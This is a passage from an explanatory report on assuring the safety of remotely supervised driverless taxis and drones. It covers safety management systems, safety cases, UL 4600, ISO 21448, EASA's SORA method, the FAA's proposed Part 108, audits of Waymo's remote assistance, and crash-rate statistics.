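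To renew their certificates, ship's officers must show that they are still competent, usually through recent service at sea. But STCW covers people serving on board, and someone who supervises ships from an office gains no time at sea. The classification society DNV has published a voluntary competence standard for remote control centres. In 2025, the International Maritime Organization planned for a binding code on autonomous ships to take effect in 2032. Until then, national authorities have to decide what a remote operator must know and whether years on a ship's bridge should count.

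## Showing that an operation is safe before it starts

Before a service opens, the operating company needs a way to manage hazards across the whole organisation and a convincing argument that this particular service is acceptably safe. A licence or training course shows what one operator can do, but not whether the company has enough operators for a power cut or what its vehicles will do when the network fails.

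### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking results and learning. Aviation regulators divide it into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. An overloaded assistance centre is a hazard that needs all four. In the invented fleet of 2,000 taxis, a disruption quadrupled the rate of help requests from every car. The 70 operators could not keep up, and 425 cars stood still.

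Policy sets out who is responsible and what they may do. For this hazard, it would state how long a car may wait for an answer and who may suspend the service. The duty manager needs written authority to do this, because suspending taxis on a Saturday night costs money and finding a director first would take time. One senior person, the accountable executive, is responsible for the whole system. At Aurora this is the chief executive, whom auditors interviewed for a review described in Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora’s High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety*.

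In risk management, staff work out what could overload the centre, how likely it is and how much harm it could do, and then choose controls. A blackout could cause an overload, but so could a software release that makes the cars less sure of themselves. The worst likely result is a stopped taxi in front of an ambulance. One control is to limit the number of cars on the road. In the disruption, each moving car sends a request every 450 seconds and takes up 20 seconds of an operator's time, so 1,400 cars would occupy

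1,400 × 20 ÷ 450 ≈ 62

of the 70 operators, who could then keep up. But this limit would take 600 taxis off the road every day to prepare for a rare event. The company might reasonably prefer software that sends fewer requests in a blackout, with the limit as a reserve measure.

Assurance means checking that the controls work. The company would measure waiting times every day, rehearse a surge, and test its alarm. The queue in the invented fleet at first grew by 57 cars a minute, so an alarm set at 50 waiting cars would sound in about a minute. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged. The company would also need to recheck its calculations when conditions change. If a new type of request takes 30 seconds to answer, 1,400 cars would need 93 operators.

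Before its Predator B crashed near Nogales, Customs and Border Protection had the data it needed to assess the operation's safety, but its staff treated the repeated console failures as routine. Someone has to be responsible for investigating what repeated failures mean. At Aurora, a safety review board regularly examines how well the company's programmes work, and the safety organisation is independent of the rest of the company.

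Safety promotion covers training and communication. Operators at the assistance centre would learn how an overload develops and why the duty manager may stop the service. They would also hear what the company did about their reports. An operator might report that the queue nearly became unmanageable last Friday, which a weekly average would hide. Operators are more likely to report such problems if the last report led to a change.

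### Claim, argument and evidence

A company can have all four parts in place and still misjudge whether a particular service is safe. A safety case addresses that specific service. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "operators rarely give wrong answers about school buses". The evidence might be the operators' test results. The argument explains why those results support the claim, for instance because the test used the same kind of video and time pressure as live work. Without that argument, a high score might only show that the test was easy.

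A short safety case for remote assistance in one city could start with the claim that assistance does not create an unacceptable risk of injury or delay the emergency services. Three narrower claims would support it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staffing:** a car blocking traffic gets an answer within 30 seconds, even in a blackout | The cars send fewer requests in a blackout, and the pool can answer the rest | A rehearsal with the whole fleet's expected requests | A real disruption with more requests or slower answers than the rehearsal |
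| **Lost links:** a car that loses its link reaches a safe place | The automation can pull over without advice | Tests that cut the link at random points on the city's streets | Cars that lose the link while waiting for advice and stay in the lane |
| **Wrong advice:** a wrong answer does not send a car into an obstacle or past a signalling school bus | The software checks paths for obstacles, and a second operator confirms every "No" about a bus | Trials with deliberately wrong answers; operators' error rates on replays | A car that follows a wrong answer; second operators who repeat the first one's mistakes |

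The claim about wrong advice is the hardest to support because the errors are rare. Suppose the cars ask about a signalling bus 100 times a day. If operators wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time, and nothing catches the mistake, one car a day will illegally pass a bus. The company might test its operators on 300 replays and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect result would be

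0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the test is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 replays without an error, and even that rate would mean an illegal pass every ten days.

A second operator helps less if both operators tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 10,000. But they watch the same video, and if the second operator repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong in one case in 200. The company has to measure how often the second operator repeats the first one's mistakes before it can rely on the second answer.

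The three claims can also fail together. A blackout increases the number of requests, may cut mobile connections and can close the depots where the cars would go. If the staffing rehearsal is run with working links, and the link tests are run with a short queue, neither covers an evening like the one in San Francisco. A reviewer should therefore look for events that would undermine several claims at once.

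Critics of safety cases worry most that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in his 2009 official review that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Listing in advance what would defeat each claim partly addresses this problem, because it forces the writers to look for evidence against their claims.

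### What UL 4600 and ISO 21448 require

Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how companies should show that they are ready to deploy driverless vehicles. Two standards give partial guidance on making a safety case.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. Conventional standards define technical features and make the manufacturer certify them, while UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to explain why the car is safe and prove it, according to Lee and Ihm's *Evaluation Standard for Safety of Autonomous Cars*. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard prescribes topics that the safety case must address but leaves the design to the company.

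The standard has little on the role of people. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, the first edition gave no guidance on human supervision of self-driving vehicles and excluded handovers between safety drivers and the automation. However, under the scope text reproduced in GlobalSpec's *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams should add whatever is relevant to their own product. Operators are relevant to a taxi that acts on their answers, so a company that left them out could hardly claim to have followed the standard's intention.

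UL 4600 also gives the public little to inspect. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer need not reveal any technical information from the safety case, and an assessment report gives the extent of the developer's conformance but not the contents of the case. The same page says the assessor's main job is to audit whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. It makes sense to give the developers this role because they know the system best, but they are also the people most likely to share a mistaken assumption.

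ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 would apply if the camera worked but low sun kept the software from recognising a school bus's stop arm. The company has to identify such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, improve the design, test the vehicle in known dangerous situations, and assess how likely it is to meet unknown ones. Lee and Ihm considered the standard's predecessor, ISO/PAS 21448, seriously limited for autonomous cars. The full standard, published in 2022, covers higher levels of automation more directly.

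| Standard | What a company must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Make a reasoned safety case that covers the prescribed topics | Use a particular design, meet a set crash rate or publish the case |
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards from the limits of a working system, and set its own criteria for acceptable risk | Meet a universal risk limit or test a fixed list of scenarios |

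Neither standard would have determined how many operators San Francisco needed, but both can make a company write down and defend its answer, which lets a reviewer find weak assumptions. UL warned that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

### SORA, a method for drones

Drone regulators have gone further and published a method that includes numbers, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). In the European Union, it applies to flights that are too risky for the rules on simple drone flights but do not need the full certification of a passenger aircraft. JARUS, an international group of experts from aviation authorities and industry, released version 2.5 in May 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in September 2025.

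SORA is meant to make drones no more dangerous to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft are. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets the target at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours in airspace where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where controllers are.

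#### A delivery drone over a suburb

This example uses an invented delivery drone that is 1.8 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. It flies by itself over a suburb, out of its remote pilot's sight. The densest area on its routes has 4,000 people per square kilometre. The ground risk classes, assurance level and containment level below come from EASA's tables, but the air risk class is assumed.

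| Step | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the drone, the routes and the procedures | Basis for the other steps |
| 2 | Finds the initial ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the population | Class 6 |
| 3 | Subtracts 1 for people sheltered by buildings and 1 for a parachute | Class 4 |
| 4 | Finds the initial air risk | Class c (assumed) |
| 5 | Limits its routes and hours to avoid other aircraft | Class b (assumed) |
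| 6 | Chooses a way to detect and avoid the remaining aircraft | Low performance requirement |
| 7 | Combines ground class 4 with air class b | Assurance level III of VI |
| 8 | Checks who is at risk if the drone flies away | Low containment |
| 9 | Looks up the safety objectives for level III | 17 objectives |
| 10 | Collects the claims and evidence | Safety portfolio |

Each step in ground class is roughly a tenfold difference in risk. By subtracting two classes, the company in effect claims that shelter and the parachute together prevent about 99% of the deaths that would otherwise follow a loss of control. Shelter counts only if most people below are protected and the drone is unlikely to break through an ordinary house. The parachute has to reduce the force of the impact, and the company must check where the wind could carry the drone, because a slow descent may take it beyond the safety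 margin around the route.

The assurance level determines how much the company has to prove. The level would be IV without the parachute, which would make the ground class 5, or if the authority rejected the company's case for lowering the air risk from c to b. At level III, the authority can accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements, but level IV requires a verification report from EASA. The company has a strong reason to argue for the lower class, so the authority should examine that argument especially carefully.

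Containment concerns the area outside the planned route and its safety margin. The company has to consider how far the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed:

30 × 180 = 5,400 metres

At level III, low containment is enough here as long as the average population density in that area stays below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the flight area. An open-air concert with 50,000 people that close would raise the requirement to medium, so the company must check the local events calendar before planning flights.

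#### How much failure the method allows

In EASA's example for level III, the total allowance is one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours. If technical problems cause a tenth of these losses, as EASA assumes, the drone and its supporting systems could cause one per 10,000 hours. The rest of the allowance covers all other causes, including crew mistakes.

At one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, a company with 100 drones that each fly ten hours a day would have one a day. Most should hurt nobody, since even an unplanned parachute landing inside the flight area counts. At the limit of one death per million hours, the same company would kill someone on the ground about every 2.7 years. SORA limits the risk per flight hour, so the total harm can grow with the fleet. Defenders can reply that people accept the same arrangement for crewed aircraft, but residents under a busy delivery route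 may still care more about the total.

#### The objectives for the remote crew

Several of the 17 objectives concern the people who supervise the drone. EASA asks for low, medium or high robustness, which combines how well a measure works with how sure the authority can be that it works. In general, a company can declare that it meets a low-robustness requirement, but it must provide evidence for a medium one and have the authority, or a reviewer the authority chooses, verify a high one.

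| Objective | Requirement at level III | What the evidence includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Procedures | High | Procedures, checklists and emergency plans that the authority has reviewed |
| 9. Training | Medium | A current syllabus and proof of theoretical and practical training |
| 16. Crew coordination | Medium | Assigned tasks, standard phrases and training in teamwork |
| 17. Fitness for duty | Medium | Set working and rest times, with a log of hours |
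| 19. Recovery from human error | Low | The designer's statement that the drone can catch or recover from mistakes |
| 20. Control station | Low | The designer's evaluation, by inspection or analysis, of whether the controls confuse or tire the crew |

The company can also use a record of successful test flights as evidence for its procedures. EASA gives 3,000 hours as suitable for level III. In June 2026 the standards body EUROCAE published guidelines on meeting the non-design objectives at levels III and IV (announced in *New Publication*, 2026), so companies no longer have to work out all of this evidence themselves.

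The requirements are stricter for procedures than for displays. At level III, the designer can approve the control station without watching a pilot use it. Demonstrations or simulations become necessary at level IV. Only level VI also requires assessing the crew's workload in emergencies and whether alarms need to be prioritized. A designer inspecting the station could miss a problem like the unranked warnings near Nogales, but a few hours in a simulator would probably reveal it.

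SORA also gives less guidance on fan-out. It can cover several drones at once, but it leaves the danger of two drones colliding to a future version. Companies with many drones are expected to have their own plan for keeping them apart. A company that wants one person to supervise 15 drones should therefore test that arrangement, as FleetScape's designers did, even if SORA lets the designer evaluate the controls on paper.

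### Part 108 and responsible organisations

In the United States, a company that wants to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight generally needs a waiver specific to its operation. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a standard route to approval, known as Part 108. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as a way to make such flights routine without case-by-case waivers.

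The proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation. Under the existing Part 107 rules, a certified remote pilot is responsible for each flight. Under Part 108, the company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for its flights, and flight coordinators to oversee the drones, which would largely fly themselves. The company would also need its own training programme, detailed records, cybersecurity measures and qualified staff who are fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Some employees would have to pass a government security check.

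This suits automated fleets. A flight coordinator does not choose the number of drones to supervise, the design of the screen or the length of the shift, so it makes little sense to hold that person responsible for the results. A rule that mainly tests individuals would also fail to cover company decisions, such as Uber's decision to leave its test operators alone in the car.

However, a coordinator trained only for one company's system may have less reason than a certified pilot to refuse an unsafe order, and less protection after refusing. A pilot's qualification does not depend on one employer, and the pilot risks losing it by flying unsafely. The company's policy should therefore let any coordinator stop a flight, and somebody outside the operations team should review cases in which a manager overruled a coordinator.

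Private pilots have a different objection. The proposal would make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically give way to drones. It allows exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. Its safety argument is strong, because a pilot can hardly give way to a small drone that is almost impossible to see. Requiring drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast would make the drones more expensive, but it would give the task of detection to the machine that can carry a sensor for it.

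The final rule has been at the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July 2026. The FAA missed its legal deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). An industry association has called for the rule to be published immediately because companies have built their plans around the deadline. The final text is not public, so the duties of supervisors and coordinators may differ from those in the proposal.

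### What the audit of Waymo's remote assistance proves

American driverless-taxi companies have no equivalent of SORA's tables, and some have turned to private auditors. TÜV SÜD visited Waymo's assistance centre in 2025 and also audited how the company builds and manages its safety cases. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed employees to see whether staff followed the policies. Waymo (2025) announced that its assistance and safety-case programmes had both passed.

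TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against a best-practice guide by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. It audited the way Waymo manages safety cases against another AVSC guide and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure of such arguments. Conformity is good evidence that Waymo has the recommended procedures and that its staff were following them at the time of the audit. It does not establish that the recommendations are sufficient or that the auditors tested every claim in the safety cases.

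Waymo's announcement omits the rate of wrong answers, the waiting times and how large a surge the operators could handle. These gaps soon mattered, because the San Francisco blackout and the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came shortly after Waymo published the results in November 2025. Waymo had stressed in the announcement that the software does not rely solely on what operators tell it, but the car in Austin still passed the bus.

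These events do not show that the auditors made a mistake. A well-run centre will sometimes give a wrong answer, and a guide to the uses of remote assistance may barely cover a city-wide power cut. An earlier review is harder to defend as a guide to performance. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD had found its programme for police, fire and ambulance crews in line with industry best practice. A year later, San Francisco's dispatchers were stuck on hold to Waymo during the blackout. The programme had trained more than 15,000 first responders, but this did not ensure that Waymo would answer dispatchers' calls promptly.

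Bijoy Bhaskaran, a director at TÜV SÜD, defends the 2025 audit as a demonstration of "procedural rigor and implementation evidence". The better argument for audits is that an auditor can sit beside the operators and read records that the companies keep confidential. An audit of procedures can also catch serious failures before anyone is hurt. At Uber, an auditor who asked how supervisors enforced the phone ban would have learned that they rarely watched the recordings.

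Koopman's test for remote assistance is whether the taxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together, and conformity to a guide that covers only the assistant's role cannot establish that. Outsiders also have little reason to treat a pass as more than a minimum, because the industry wrote the guide, Waymo hired the auditor, and Waymo announced the result. This arrangement is common in certification and does not mean that the auditors were biased.

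An auditor with the same access could check results as well as procedures. It could insert difficult replays into ordinary shifts without telling the operators, and call the emergency line during a simulated surge. Waymo could keep the replays secret so that nobody could rehearse them, and still publish how many answers were wrong and how long callers waited.

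## Measuring reliability in operation

A safety case predicts how a service will perform, and the company can check that prediction against the service's operating record if it counts the right things. Reliability means doing the task without failure, and safety means avoiding harm. A taxi that stops whenever its software is unsure may be safe for its passenger, but it is unreliable, and it is a hazard when it blocks an ambulance. Reliable service can also be unsafe, as it would be if a taxi completed its trips but endangered children by driving past every signalling school bus.

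### What to count

Companies need several measures, because most of them can improve for a bad reason or worsen for a good one.

| Measure | Counted per | What it tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed without a rescue | 1,000 trips | Reliability for passengers | Improves if the company refuses difficult trips |
| Requests for help | 1,000 miles | Dependence on operators | Improves if cars guess instead of asking |
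| Wrong answers | 1,000 answers of one type | Operators' accuracy | Worsens if better software leaves only the hard questions |
| Time spent blocking a lane | 1,000 miles | Harm to other traffic | An average hides one long blockage outside a fire station |
| Injury crashes | Million miles | Safety | Too rare to judge a small fleet |
| Lost links | 100 flight hours | Dependence on a drone's fallback plan | Improves if drones stay close to a mast |
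| Losses of control | 100,000 flight hours | Danger to people below | Improves with longer flights if most losses happen at take-off or landing |

Raw crash counts mostly reflect fleet size. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

Measuring crashes per trip instead of per mile also changes the result. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Someone who leaves their own car at home and takes a Waymo for five miles causes about ten miles of driving. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but because this trip involves about twice the driving, the reduction for the trip is only about 64%. The per-mile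 and per-trip reductions are closer if the alternative is a taxi with a human driver, which also travels empty between passengers.

Some statistics used to measure harm instead measure reliability. Companies tow an automated vehicle that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow does not always indicate a serious crash, as it normally would. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in US federal reports after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did.

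### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain kind of failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no failures occur in n trips or flight hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 trips without a rescue, a taxi company can be 95% confident that fewer than three trips in 10,000 need one. One failure raises the bound to 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to 6.3 ÷ n.

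The rule applies only to conditions like those in the record. A million trips on ordinary days are poor evidence of how the taxis would handle a power cut, because a power cut affects all the taxis in a city at once. To estimate that risk, the company has to count power cuts instead of trips. If its taxis had operated through three power cuts without a serious failure, the chance of a serious failure in the next one could still be as high as 63%.

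#### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet did no worse, the fleet would have to drive about

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

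Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. They cover over four million miles a week, so they passed 275 million in early July. No other American company publishes figures showing that it has reached 275 million. Nuro, for instance, reported 1.7 million autonomous miles in its letter to Markey.

The RAND condition required driving the distance without a death, so reaching the distance alone does not meet it. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in one of the others. Waymo's car did not cause the crash, but the human death rate includes people killed by someone else's driving, so the crash counts. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo also accumulated most of its miles while carrying the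 public, so its record does not refute the argument about proof before release.

RAND's larger figures depend on how much safer the cars are. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proof that it is safer. If it had 80% fewer fatal crashes, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance. At its current pace, Waymo will reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

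The human benchmark is also disputed. Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead raises RAND's figure from 275 million miles to about 300 million. Waymo points out that a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so a fleet that counts each of its own crashed vehicles should compare itself with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes, which raises the human benchmark rate. The human rate also changes from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

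*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), makes a better comparison by using local data to compare Waymo with human drivers in the same cities. Away from freeways, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six. Waymo's published figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo does not say how many of the three were fatal, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. A fleet with the human rate would have at most one fatal crash over that distance about 2% of the time, and at most three about 15% of the time.

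### Waymo's crash record

The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. The table covers all of Waymo's driverless miles on surface streets up to June 2026 and includes crashes regardless of who caused them. The intervals are calculated from the number of crashes, taking the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
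|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The first row has the widest interval because it is based on three crashes, against an expected 58. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo classifies these injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

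To estimate the human rates, Waymo takes police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the any-injury row, it assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles.

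The improvement varies greatly between types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

In most of these rear-end crashes, the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Even if driverless cars brake abruptly or stop unexpectedly, as some suspect, the effect is not large enough to make other drivers hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars.

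#### An independent comparison

The IIHS study is particularly useful because its researchers did not work for Waymo and used a different method. Companies have to report far less serious collisions than human drivers do, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Even counting doubtful cases, only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard.

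Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in which crashes reach the police may explain this gap, and the figures support that explanation. More than half of the human crashes in San Francisco's police records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's police therefore probably record fewer minor crashes, which would understate the human crash rate there. Based on Teoh and colleagues' rates, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers.

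Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in that city. It assumes that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's weighting towards busy districts, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, including those with injuries too slight for most people to call the police. Both methods show a large improvement, and the gap between 76% and 90% comes largely from differences in counting.

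Waymo's results in Austin show how unreliable a crash rate can be when it is based on few crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate there was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes. After 21 million miles in the city by June 2026, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

#### What the comparisons leave out

Empty driverless taxis lower the share of crashes that cause injury, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless-car crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of comparable crashes by human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. They do not affect how often cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags open have fallen about as much as crashes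 with injuries.

The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so researchers cannot easily calculate a crash rate for them. Newer cars alone do not explain Waymo's better record. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

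A low average crash rate can coexist with a higher risk for some groups of people. Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), argues that a low net failure rate alone will not make society accept a technology that transfers risk to others or drives negligently. Cyclists may have been one such group in the IIHS study, where Waymo's rate of crashes with them was 19% higher than the human rate. But Waymo had only three such crashes, and the data were consistent with anything from a 62% decrease to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's later figures show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

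Averages over several years can likewise hide a bad software release. Waymo's cars drive about 17 million miles a month and would normally have 11 or 12 injury crashes in that time, so a release that doubled the rate would soon be noticeable. Serious crashes are so rare that even if a release made them ten times as common, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of a month without any.

The results also come from only one company, operating on streets it has mapped. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. Crash rates don't count blocking an ambulance or illegally passing a school bus unless a collision follows.

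### Drone accidents per flight hour

Aviation authorities usually count accidents per flight hour. In 2010, a Federal Aviation Administration official told Congress that Customs and Border Protection's drones had flown 5,688 hours and had 52.7 accidents per 100,000 hours. That was more than seven times the rate of 7.1 for general aviation, which covers private and most other non-airline flying. The drone rate was based on just three accidents, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 11 to 154 per 100,000 hours, though even the low end of that range is higher than the general aviation rate.

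At an assumed speed of 200 mph, those flights covered about 1.1 million miles, with 2.6 accidents per million miles. That is about four times Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but the two rates cover different events, since a drone accident may destroy the aircraft without hurting anyone, as happened near Nogales. Miles are also a poor measure of a border patrol's work, because a drone can circle over one valley all night.

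A comparison of death rates depends on whether they are measured per hour, per mile or per delivery. Europe's method for assessing drone flights sets a limit of one death on the ground per million flight hours. RAND's figure for American roads is equivalent to 0.27 deaths per million hours at the 25 mph it assumed for test cars. The drone limit allows nearly four times as many deaths per hour, but only about 1.4 times as many per mile for a delivery drone flying at 67 mph. The road figure also includes people inside the vehicles, while the drone figure covers only people on the ground. A city choosing between drones and vans would learn more from deaths per million parcels, since one van carries many parcels on each trip.

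### When a person and a machine share the work

Waymo's crash rates measure its software and remote operators together, so they do not show whether the operators make the cars safer. To find out, the company has to compare the operators' answers with what the software would have done by itself on the same requests.

A hypothetical fleet meets a million situations. Its software handles 999,000 of them alone and makes ten mistakes. It refers the other 1,000 to human supervisors. In those situations, the software's best option would be wrong 10% of the time.

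| Who decides the 1,000 difficult cases | Mistakes in those cases | Mistakes in all |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 100 | 110 |
| Operators who are wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 60 |
| Operators who are wrong 15% of the time | 150 | 160 |

Assistance helps only if operators are wrong on less than 10% of these requests. An operator who reads ordinary streets correctly 98% of the time may still get 10% or more of the requests wrong, because the software sends only confusing scenes. Comparing the operators' 5% error rate with the software's overall rate of about 0.01% would be equally misleading, because nearly all the situations included in the overall rate are easy.

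A company can directly measure whether its operators answer questions more reliably than the software. The software would record its best guess before it received the operator's answer, and reviewers would later use the recordings to establish which was right. If the software were better on some type of question, the company could stop sending operators that type or train them to answer it.

The software may also catch some of the operators' mistakes. Suppose operators are wrong on 5% of requests, and the software's check would miss 10% of wrong answers. Multiplying the two gives

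0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or five uncaught mistakes per 1,000 requests. This is correct only if the two failures are independent. Heavy rain could blur the operator's video and confuse the car's sensors at the same time.

| Conditions | Share of requests | Operator is wrong | Check would miss a mistake | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 10% | 32% | 55% | 17.6% |
| Other weather | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
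| All requests | 100% | 5% | 10% | 1.85% |

The averages in the bottom row are still 5% and 10%, but both protections now fail together on 18 or 19 requests per 1,000 instead of five. A company that tested its operators and its software separately, each across all kinds of weather, would underestimate the danger almost fourfold. It should multiply the two rates within each condition and then add the results. In this example, suspending the service in heavy rain would prevent about 95% of the uncaught mistakes.

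### The dispute over intervention rates

Seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their operators intervene, and several explained why. Aurora said only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly as its technology improves, and that figures from different companies are not comparable because the industry has no standard definition. It also treats the rate as confidential information that competitors could exploit. Nuro warned that the details Markey requested could expose security weaknesses, private data or trade secrets.

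The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that companies making bold claims about safety and autonomy should tell the public how often operators help their cars, because frequent help would mean the cars still depend heavily on people. It considers Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's operators can drive the cars themselves.

The companies' strongest argument against publishing request rates concerns definitions, because a question about litter on the back seat and a question about a school bus would each count as one request. This problem calls for agreed categories and doesn't justify withholding the rates altogether. Companies can also publish a rate that changes, as Waymo does with its crash rates, which it updates regularly. Security is a good reason to withhold network designs, but it is hard to see how an attacker could use the average number of requests per 1,000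 miles.

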